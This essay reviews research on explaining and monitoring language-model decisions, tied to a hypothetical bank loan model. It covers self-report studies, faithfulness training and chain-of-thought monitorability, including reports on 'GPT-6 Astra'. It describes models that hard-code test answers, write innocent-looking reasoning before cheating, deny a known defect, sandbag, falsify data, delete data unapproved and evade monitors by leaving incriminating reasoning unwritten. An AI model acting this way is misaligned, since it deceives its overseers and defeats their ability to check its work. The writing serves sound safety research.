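$$P(\text{factor exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + 1 - p}$$

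Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% suspicion that the bank's model uses applicants' districts. If the method detects such factors 25% of the time, finding nothing lowers the suspicion only to about 16%. With a 90% detection rate, it would fall to about 2%. The 25% is illustrative. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying results for a quarter of prompts, but that isn't a detection rate for hidden factors, which nobody has measured for ordinary models. They likewise conclude that if their methods failed to find a problem, this would be only modest evidence against the model being dangerous.

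A positive finding needs less coverage. If suppressing a group of features reliably changes a decision, those features matter to it, even if much of the network remains unexplained. This is why the interventions on the cosine problem and the reward-pleasing model are convincing even though the graphs behind them are incomplete. Karvonen and Marks likewise reduced hiring bias without a full account of how the models assessed applicants. A feature that explains nothing on its own can still suggest a question, as happened with the models that were sceptical of AI regulation.

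Lindsey and colleagues make a similar case for their own method. They think it could help with safety audits by sometimes exposing a problem that the outputs don't reveal, but that its gaps are far too large for anyone to certify a model as safe. By that standard, if the bank's auditor found that suppressing district features turned a refusal into an approval, that would be enough to reopen the applicant's case, even if the auditor couldn't explain the rest of the decision.

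## Self-reports, and training models to explain themselves accurately

Tracing one decision through a network can take an expert hours, and the result is often incomplete. Asking the bank's model how heavily it weighs an applicant's district would take seconds, but the answer is useful only if the model can access information about its own decisions and tends to report it truthfully. Preference training doesn't directly reward either, so some researchers have measured how much information models can access about their own decisions, and others have tried to train models to report it.

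### Reporting the weights behind a choice

To grade a self-report, a researcher has to know the right answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by giving models new preferences. They made up 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and each character had five random weights between −100 and +100. The character chooses the option with the higher total

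$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's normalized value on it. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −60 for ceiling height and +30 for quiet. A condo that scores 0.5 higher on both then loses 30 points and gains 15, so he takes the other one if the rest is equal.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the attribute weights behind those choices. They used another 50 choices per character to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They then trained the models on correct reports of these weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

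| Correlation between reported weights and the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after training on other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

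The controls are good. The weights were random, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense, and the original models' reports were almost useless. The models also couldn't infer their preferences by rereading their choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports.

Training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what someone like Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is closer to an auditor's situation, but an outsider could also guess these preferences well. Most models probably assume that buyers like large condos, and the training may have taught GPT-4o to turn such assumptions into better-scaled numbers. Having a different model guess the same weights would test this, but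 the reported results don't include that comparison.

Plunkett and colleagues suggest that learning to choose by certain weights may, as a side effect, have taught the models to name those weights. They don't claim that the models introspected. An auditor could use accurate reports however they arise. But if the accuracy is a side effect of this kind of fine-tuning, there is less reason to trust a model's reports about decisions it learned to make in some other way.

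### Noticing an inserted concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested more directly whether models can access their own activations in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). He found the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept, then added it while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never claimed to notice anything when Lindsey injected nothing. He also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, to check that the injection didn't simply make the model say yes.

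In the successful trials, the model reported an unusual thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred the thought from its own text, as an outside reader would. But even under the best conditions, the model failed in four trials out of five. Noticing a foreign concept is also much simpler than knowing which of several familiar factors led to a refusal.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model's judgement of its own intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, but the explanation it gave was false.

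### Self-knowledge or a good guess

A model could explain its choices accurately by drawing on general knowledge of how people and models behave, just as people often correctly guess why someone else made a choice. Accurate reports alone don't rule this out. One test is whether a model can describe itself more accurately than other models can describe it. Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to predict their own outputs did so better than other models could. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model could do this by silently working out its answer and then describing it, which doesn't require any information about why it gives that answer.

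Harry Mayne and colleagues applied the comparison to explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). An observer model predicted how another model would answer a changed question, with and without that model's explanation of its original answer. Across 18 models, the observer made 11% to 37% fewer errors when it had the explanation. A 25% reduction, for example, would raise accuracy from 80% to 85%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for it, even when the other models were stronger. This is some of the best evidence that self-explanations contain information an outsider lacks. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, and a bank that sent one to every refused applicant would have no easy way to identify the misleading ones.

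*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, is more sceptical. Like Sarkar, it argues that a model produces explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to separate information about that process, so the explanations are unlikely to reflect introspection. Lindsey's results count against the claim that models never have such access, though they don't show that models use it when they explain ordinary decisions. The paper's objection to current faithfulness tests is harder to answer. These tests compare a model's behaviour on similar prompts, but even asking for an explanation, or adding "Please answer this question", can lower the model's performance. A researcher may then attribute a change to a factor planted in the prompt when the wording caused it.

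### Rewarding a model for naming real causes

If models have some access to the causes of their answers, training might make them disclose those causes. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned a planted-cue test into a reward. One illustrative question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The training works as follows:

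1. The model answers the question with and without an inserted word, such as "secretly", or a hint, such as a teacher's opinion.
2. If the answer changes, for example from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the insertion counts as influential.
3. In a new context, the model sees the question with the insertion and its own answer, and explains the answer.
4. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise.

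A model can't do well in training by always mentioning the insertion, because the insertion was influential in only half of the training examples. Cheah and colleagues evaluate the result by measuring the correlation between whether the insertion was influential and whether the model mentions it. If a model mentions the insertion in 40 of 50 cases where it mattered and in 10 of 50 where it didn't, the correlation is 0.6. A model that always or never mentions it scores zero.

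With inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.40 in a Qwen model of the same size. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned this about equally well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55. They still mostly failed to name the words when explaining their answers, so a model can evidently learn to detect an influence on its answer without learning to disclose it.

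The results for hints are harder to interpret because Cheah and colleagues report the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, although the scores measure different tasks. Both scores are unlikely to match by chance, so one pair may be a copying error.

The models trained to disclose also got modestly better at the yes/no task. Their improved disclosure carried over to question sets held out of training, but hardly to other kinds of influence. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training only on inserted words, and training on hints didn't help with inserted words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A bank could therefore train its model to disclose when a teacher's opinion influenced it and still not learn whether the applicant's district did.

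This reward avoids the main weakness of a blind judge because it depends on how the model behaves when the input changes. Ferreira and colleagues' proposal to show a reward model causal evidence uses the same idea. But the reward covers only one planted factor, so the rest of the explanation can be false. The software detects a mention by looking for forms of the inserted word, so "the word *secretly* made no difference" would count as disclosure.

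Cheah and colleagues looked for signs of gaming. The trained models didn't copy more of the prompt into their explanations, but they wrote shorter ones, especially when they detected no influence, which lowers the risk of a false mention. The researchers also warn that they computed the influence labels from the original model and didn't update them, so the scores may have risen partly because the models' decisions moved towards those labels.

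### Sending the answer through the written reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change which parts of the text shape the weights. Their starting point is that a model can get information from the prompt to its answer either through the chain of thought or by a shortcut past it. They want a chain that meets three conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: someone who reads only the chain can predict the answer.
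- *Completeness*: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to that prediction.
- *Necessity*: changing the chain changes the answer.

For completeness and necessity, they mainly rely on gradients. Let $g_t$ be how strongly a tiny change in the representation of token $t$ would affect the model's loss on its answer. The chain's share of the total is

$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t\in \text{chain}} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

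The prompt's share, calculated in the same way, indicates how much the model uses the shortcut. To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled 14-billion-parameter R1 model in 54.3%. The gradient measures ranked the two models correctly, but an alternative measure of necessity reversed the order. This is weak validation, because a measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly by luck.

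CoT Gradient is the most consistent of their four training methods. The model writes its reasoning and answer and is rewarded for a correct answer as usual, but only the token positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight update. Training therefore gives less reinforcement to copying a hint straight from the prompt to the answer.

Jia and colleagues compared CoT Gradient with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, arithmetic problems came with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. The model given ordinary training learned to follow the guess but seldom mentioned it. CoT Gradient made the model mention the guess more often and answer more accurately when the guess was wrong. In a code-repair task, models could pass the visible tests with a table of hard-coded answers. Models trained with either method cheated this way, and only about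 32% of the repairs passed hidden tests. The hard-coding almost never showed up in the models' reasoning after ordinary training, but it did much more often after CoT Gradient.

In the third setting, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems without hints, then tested with wrong hints. Models trained with either method followed the hints about equally often. Mentions of the hints became rarer during ordinary training, but with CoT Gradient, about 90% of the chains of thought that led to hint-following answers mentioned the hint, by a lenient criterion. Accuracy without hints didn't fall. This is better evidence of transfer than Cheah and colleagues have, because training included no cues.

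However, the lenient criterion weakens the result. In the arithmetic task, it counts any chain that contains the hinted number, so a model that follows a hint of 42 and writes a false derivation ending in 42 would pass without mentioning the hint. Jia and colleagues also measured explicit acknowledgement in the third setting. It held steady with CoT Gradient and declined with ordinary training, which is more convincing than the 90% figure.

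More fundamentally, this kind of information flow does not guarantee candour. Arditi and colleagues' loan model, which mostly followed its own slanted reasoning, would do quite well on all three conditions without ever giving nationality as a reason. Forcing a model to rely on its chain of thought makes it harder for a hidden factor to bypass that reasoning, but the factor can still influence the decision through a slanted argument.

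### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. For each prompt $x$, the model writes 16 chains $z_1,\dots,z_{16}$ and an output for each. The score for output $o$ with its own chain $z$ is

$$\hat I = \log \pi(o\mid z,x) \;-\; \log\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o\mid z_k,x)\right)$$

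The first term is high if the output is likely after its own chain. The second subtracts how likely it is after the model's other chains. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the model would have given the same output whatever chain it wrote, the score is zero. In training, the researchers divide the score by the length of the output and cap the reward. They don't need human labels or a monitor.

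Anwar and colleagues tested this in three tasks where the model could cheat, such as mathematics problems in which the checker accepted any negative number. Part of the reward came from a monitor that read the model's reasoning and approved it if it looked honest. As the blind-judge argument predicts, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning before a dishonest answer. In two of the tasks, the reasoning became misleading even without the monitor's reward. Adding the informativeness reward preserved the monitor's accuracy and prevented or eliminated cheating in the mathematics task and one coding task. In the third task, translating theorems into formal language, it only reduced cheating.

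They also used the reward as a separate training stage, with a penalty for changing the model's answers. One test used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that the researchers had first trained to reason more briefly. A judge model rated *coverage*, or how fully the chain contained the reasoning needed to reproduce the answer:

| Version of the model | Coverage (0 to 1) | Median reasoning length (tokens) | Accuracy |
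|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 886 | 45% |
| Trained for brevity | 0.74 | 256 | 46% |
| Then rewarded for informativeness, stronger penalty | 0.81 | 341 | 47% |
| Then rewarded for informativeness, weaker penalty | 0.86 | 598 | 46% |

The judge's ratings weren't part of the reward, so the gain carried over to a measure the model hadn't trained on. Part of the gain probably comes from length, since longer chains can cover more.

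The most dramatic result comes from a customer-support model that had learned to deny a product defect and keep its intention out of its reasoning. Before the new training, it denied the defect in 75.7% of cases, and a monitor reading the chain of thought judged its honesty correctly 72.8% of the time. Afterwards, it never denied the defect and the monitor was always right. But a monitor that labeled every response honest would also have scored 100%, because there was no deception left to detect. The training made the model honest about the defect, which is valuable, but we can't tell from this result whether its reasoning would now reveal a deception.

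A similar change occurred when the researchers tried to get Qwen3-32B to write down its suspicion that a prompt was a test. The share of chains that mentioned a test rose from 11.8% to 23.0% and 28.1% with the two stronger penalties, but fell to 7.2% with the weakest. At every setting, the model also complied with only 5% to 12% of harmful requests, down from 34%, although the reward had no term for refusals. Anwar and colleagues can't tell whether the training revealed suspicions that the model already had or created new ones. A bank that trained its model this way might get more informative explanations, but the training might also change the model's decisions.

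In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a December post about the later version of this work, Bakker and Anwar report gains on models whose reasoning had not been deliberately degraded first. Monitors and probes got better at predicting unsafe responses, and the chain of thought became more relevant to the final answer.

The mathematics also shows why this reward can't guarantee a useful explanation. Let $Y$ be the property that the monitor is looking for, such as cheating. The information that the chain $Z$ gives about the output $O$ then splits into two parts:

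$$I(O;Z\mid X) = I(Y;Z\mid X) + I(O;Z\mid Y,X)$$

Only the first part helps the monitor, but training rewards the sum, so a chain of thought could be rewarded for predicting every detail of a program except whether it cheats. The theory also assumes that $Y$ can be determined from the prompt and output, as cheating in code often can. One refusal isn't enough to determine whether an applicant's district caused it, so the result applies to monitorability and doesn't extend directly to faithfulness.

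The model itself supplies the probabilities used in the score, so a chain of thought written in a code that only the model understands could earn the full reward. Anwar and colleagues found anecdotal signs of this in one environment and suggest having an outside monitor calculate the probabilities instead.

### Confessions with their own reward

All these methods try to improve the explanation or reasoning that accompanies an answer. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI instead train GPT-5-Thinking to write a separate confession after its answer, reporting whether it followed its instructions and the policies that apply to it. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the answer.

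This removes the penalty for admitting to cheating in the earlier example of the forbidden aid. The model can keep any reward it got by cheating and get more by reporting that it cheated.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including inventing facts, breaking instructions and cheating on tests. On average, the model both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. Joglekar and colleagues describe the improvement from training as modest, because the model often confessed honestly before it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking the model to confess, rather than from training it to.

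The tasks differed from those used in training, which is encouraging. But the judge still has to know whether a confession is true. Joglekar and colleagues assume that admitting a fault is usually easier than inventing a convincing cover story, and they found this most plausible for blatant misbehaviour. The assumption is weaker for a bias that the model can't detect in itself. If the bank forbids using districts and the model uses them without representing this as a violation, it could sincerely report that it complied.

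Separate rewards also don't rule out the spillover described in the theoretical section. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs made its reasoning look safe too, even though the monitor had no access to the reasoning. Strong pressure to make answers look good might affect confessions in the same way.

### Gains that need a different test

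Some of the improvement in any of these experiments could come from reinforcement learning in general. Zidi Xiong, Shan Chen and Himabindu Lakkaraju report in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor even when that isn't the goal. They link this to narrower, more predictable responses. A fair comparison therefore needs a model trained with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues include one, as do Anwar and colleagues in their cheating tasks. Cheah and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning and with the original models, so they can't separate the effect of their reward as clearly.

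Researchers should also test a trained model with a method that works differently from its reward. CoT Gradient changes how gradients pass through the chain of thought, so a better gradient score is weak evidence that it works, and it is stronger evidence if the model acknowledges a hint that never appeared in training. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts follow Chen and colleagues' suggestion by rewarding chains of thought that help a second model predict the first one's answers to changed questions. Testing a model trained that way on new changed questions would be useful, but switching off a suspected factor in the model's activations would be a more independent check.

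A rater's preference can depend only on whether an explanation sounds right. These rewards all depend on something more, but they can still favor an inaccurate explanation in narrower cases, when it mentions the right word, gives a chain of reasoning that leads reliably to the answer, or includes a confession that the judge can't check. Whether a model exploits these weaknesses depends on the details of training. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that models learned to obfuscate their reasoning in some earlier experiments with such pressure and stayed legible in others. It proposes a framework for predicting which rewards will cause obfuscation.

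Most of the models in these experiments are also small. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well OpenAI's models can reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase control over the chain's contents. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Targeted training can still make a model easier to monitor than an otherwise identical one, even if each new generation starts from a worse position. Developers would then have to repeat the training, and test it again, for every new model.

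## Observations of released models

Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial model or examine its weights, but the developer can measure how much the model's reasoning reveals and publish the result with each release. OpenAI has published such measurements since December 2025, and the results changed sharply within a year.

### What the monitor sees and has to predict

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In each one, a model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The questions are of three kinds:

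- Did a change that the researchers made, such as adding a hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, on a problem with only a few valid solutions?
- Does the output have some measurable property, such as code that cheats on its tests?

Besides the task itself, the monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or all of these. Its basic score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

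where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores about 0.25.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. OpenAI trained each model in that comparison only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

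OpenAI's models were generally very monitorable, but they did badly on Scruples, a task that tests whether a monitor can detect sycophancy from the reasoning. This weakness matters for preference training. Flattery requires little reasoning, so there may be nothing to write down.

The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. The reasoning that the models wrote before replying gave monitors more information than the replies alone. OpenAI concluded that the models weren't forthcoming in their answers to the user. The bank's auditor could therefore find information in the model's reasoning that isn't in the applicant's letter.

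*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these evaluations, reports that they can detect simple models trained to obscure their reasoning. But a falling score doesn't always mean that reasoning has become less revealing. During one OpenAI training run, the score on a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to drop late in reinforcement learning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the drop to noise. The researchers' intervention had almost stopped affecting the model's answers, so the monitor had little influence to detect.

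They address this by splitting the data. For each problem, they have 30 runs with the intervention and 30 without. They use 60% of the runs to check that the effect is too large to be due to chance, and score the monitor on the rest. OpenAI's later results use this filter.

### Models that could rarely control their reasoning

Monitoring is more trustworthy if models can't easily change what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of this called CoT-Control. It combines more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. A model's controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow these instructions.

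The 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised compliance slightly. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

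Following a harmless instruction about style differs from hiding a motive, and OpenAI calls the test a practical proxy. A model might be bad at writing in lower case but still good at hiding a motive when that only requires not mentioning something, such as an applicant's district.

Few figures are available for other developers' models. According to a summary of the March study on the website Greverse, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 2.7% of instructions about its reasoning and 61.9% of instructions about its output. GPT-5.2 Thinking complied with 0.2% of instructions about its reasoning. Claude's difficulty was therefore mostly with controlling its reasoning, not with the instructions themselves. OpenAI's December comparison included outside models only if their full reasoning was accessible. It covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking, but no Google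 model.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model six months later on 3 September, reports that Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At the same length, its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking followed it in 16.1% and 1.7%, respectively. In one test, Astra was told to think about anything except a history question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered the question correctly.

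The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before its release, also found a large increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. AISI also found that Astra could do much more without written reasoning. When the models had to answer at once, Astra got half of the mathematics problems right at a difficulty that takes people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

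OpenAI describes the fall in monitorability as substantial. The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths when given only the reasoning, and it also did worse when given everything. It did better with Astra when given only actions and outputs.

Most of the gap in the reasoning-only scores came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. This is roughly what one would expect if Astra simply needed to write less.

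Two tests don't fit that account. One concerned destructive actions, and in the other a patient's stated opinion influenced the model's answer to a health question. Even in long chains of thought, Astra gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale" for answers that the researchers' intervention had shifted. This is the kind of unfaithfulness that planted-cue tests look for.

In the same health test, however, Astra cited the patient's opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did. The explanations to the user improved while the reasoning became less revealing, and a single openness score would not show that difference.

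OpenAI also ran adversarial tests, in which it instructed Astra to do something forbidden without a monitor noticing. Monitors that read only the reasoning missed far more than they had with Sol. In one test, telling Astra about such a monitor lowered the detection rate, though in another it made no difference. Monitors that also saw actions caught nearly all the attempted sabotage but were poor at recognising deliberate underperformance, which OpenAI concluded it probably couldn't catch reliably.

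Astra failed to conceal reasoning that it needed for a hard task. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought, which agrees with the theoretical argument about hard tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Astra is hard to monitor* that a model could write out the innocent parts of a forbidden task and leave only the incriminating part unwritten. OpenAI's test doesn't address this objection, because it used mathematics problems in which the monitor was looking for the working itself.

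The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to its system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

In one case, reading the reasoning made monitoring worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. AISI points out that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily required AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. A persuasive rationale might also have led the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise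 have flagged, much as persuasive arguments misled the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. The result is a worrying exception to OpenAI's general finding from December.

### Less visible reasoning and better behaviour

A model can become harder to monitor without behaving worse, and on several tests Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model write the final turn, and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra also received fewer flags for less serious misbehaviour, though it was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

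Reduced visibility could account for part of the difference between Astra and Sol, because the monitor may have missed more of what Astra did. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions, since monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra in the other tests.

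Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran a simulated research task in which a model could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Researchers can count false labels without reading any reasoning, so this comparison doesn't depend on monitorability. However, it may not predict behaviour outside the test. In 41.1% of samples at one setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, and Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

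Exame also describes a November study in which OpenAI checked six models for the same suspicion that appeared in Apollo's tests. Depending on the model, the suspicion appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined.

Other results were less favourable to Astra. AISI put it in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's claim that Astra is its best-aligned model unjustified, partly because some of the evidence comes from reading the chain of thought, which OpenAI now trusts less. His objection is stronger against claims about Astra's motives than against counts of what the model did.

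### Why monitorability fell

A few days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist offered three reasons in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026): models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, they can do more without writing any, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they grade from the text they leave alone. Preferences about a model's messages could then influence its reasoning, although Pachocki doesn't estimate how much this contributes.

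The November 2026 study by Pachocki and colleagues supports part of this account. It linked better pretraining to better reasoning without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning and model-generated data to greater controllability. According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, models with more control weren't more successful at evading monitors in separate tests. Astra had more control than Sol and evaded monitors more often, but the two models differed in too many other ways to establish a causal link.

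The finding about reinforcement learning appears to reverse the March result, in which Olmo 3 lost nearly all its control during such training. Consistent with the November study, the September system card reports that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, an increase OpenAI had not seen in earlier models.

The two results can both be right. The Olmo model was small and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, where following instructions about style wasn't rewarded, so it may have lost that skill. If its chains of thought grew longer during training, that would also have lowered its score, since long chains are harder to control. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessors at equal lengths, so length doesn't explain Astra's rise in controllability. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always change controllability in the same direction,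 and what the training rewards probably matters more than the method. OpenAI has not yet identified the cause of Astra's rise.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Architecture is the most contested explanation. Shortly after Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses *recurrent depth*, in which a network processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. Each extra pass adds computation that never appears as words, which increases what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call opaque serial depth.

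OpenAI considers the effect small. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Tomek Korbak, who worked on the monitorability tests at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture. In the system card, OpenAI expresses confidence only that architecture did not cause the change in controllability, which leaves open how much it contributed to Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. The November study found that some architectural changes do improve that ability.

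Mowshowitz accepts that Astra uses the technique sparingly but doubts that general progress explains the rest. He would have expected Astra to manage problems of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, but AISI measured 30.9 minutes. He extrapolated his estimate by eye, and contaminated test problems could explain some of the excess. He also suggests other possible causes, such as indirect pressure on the reasoning, or pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of developers monitoring that reasoning.

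Pachocki's comparison is also incomplete because it uses GPT-4 as the baseline instead of Sol. Doubling a model's depth may more than double its ability. In He and colleagues' small transformers, going from four layers to eight more than tripled the number of rotations a model could track. Large models may behave differently, but "only twice as deep" isn't necessarily reassuring. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the extra passes, but OpenAI has published no such comparison for Astra.

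Many critics worry less about Astra than about its successors. Before the details were known, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the reported design might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He mainly feared that developers would extend it until models reason almost entirely in their activations. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a doubling of GPT-4's depth, but he too feared a slide towards many more passes. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind.

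### Reasoning graded by accident

A developer can also damage monitorability by mistakenly letting a reward depend on the chain of thought. OpenAI's policy is to avoid such rewards, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded some reasoning text during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's assessment of the harm. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of this kind took place for Astra, so it doesn't think a repeat of the accident explains the decline.

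Mowshowitz, citing Anthropic's own risk report, says the company had a similar accident. He suggests this may be why Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's. The March figures are compatible with that, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.7% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2%. But the companies' models differ in almost every way, and Astra has since reached a high level of control with no significant grading, as far as OpenAI can tell.

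### Preference training in a finished model

None of these measurements isolates the effect of preference training. Astra and Sol differ in pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning, and OpenAI states that its alignment work on Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Preferences also enter at more than one stage of training. Pachocki describes a common method in which an AI judge rewards actions that are consistent with a preference model or a written set of principles. This is part of the same reinforcement learning that trains the model to accomplish goals. If Astra gives a health answer with a rationale that looks independent, an outsider can't tell whether it learned to do this from raters' preferences, the pretraining text or a reward for correct answers.

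Checkpoints like those released for Olmo 3 would help, and a few outsiders may soon get closer to that kind of access. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of interventions in training. It will assess several claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. It plans to publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence.
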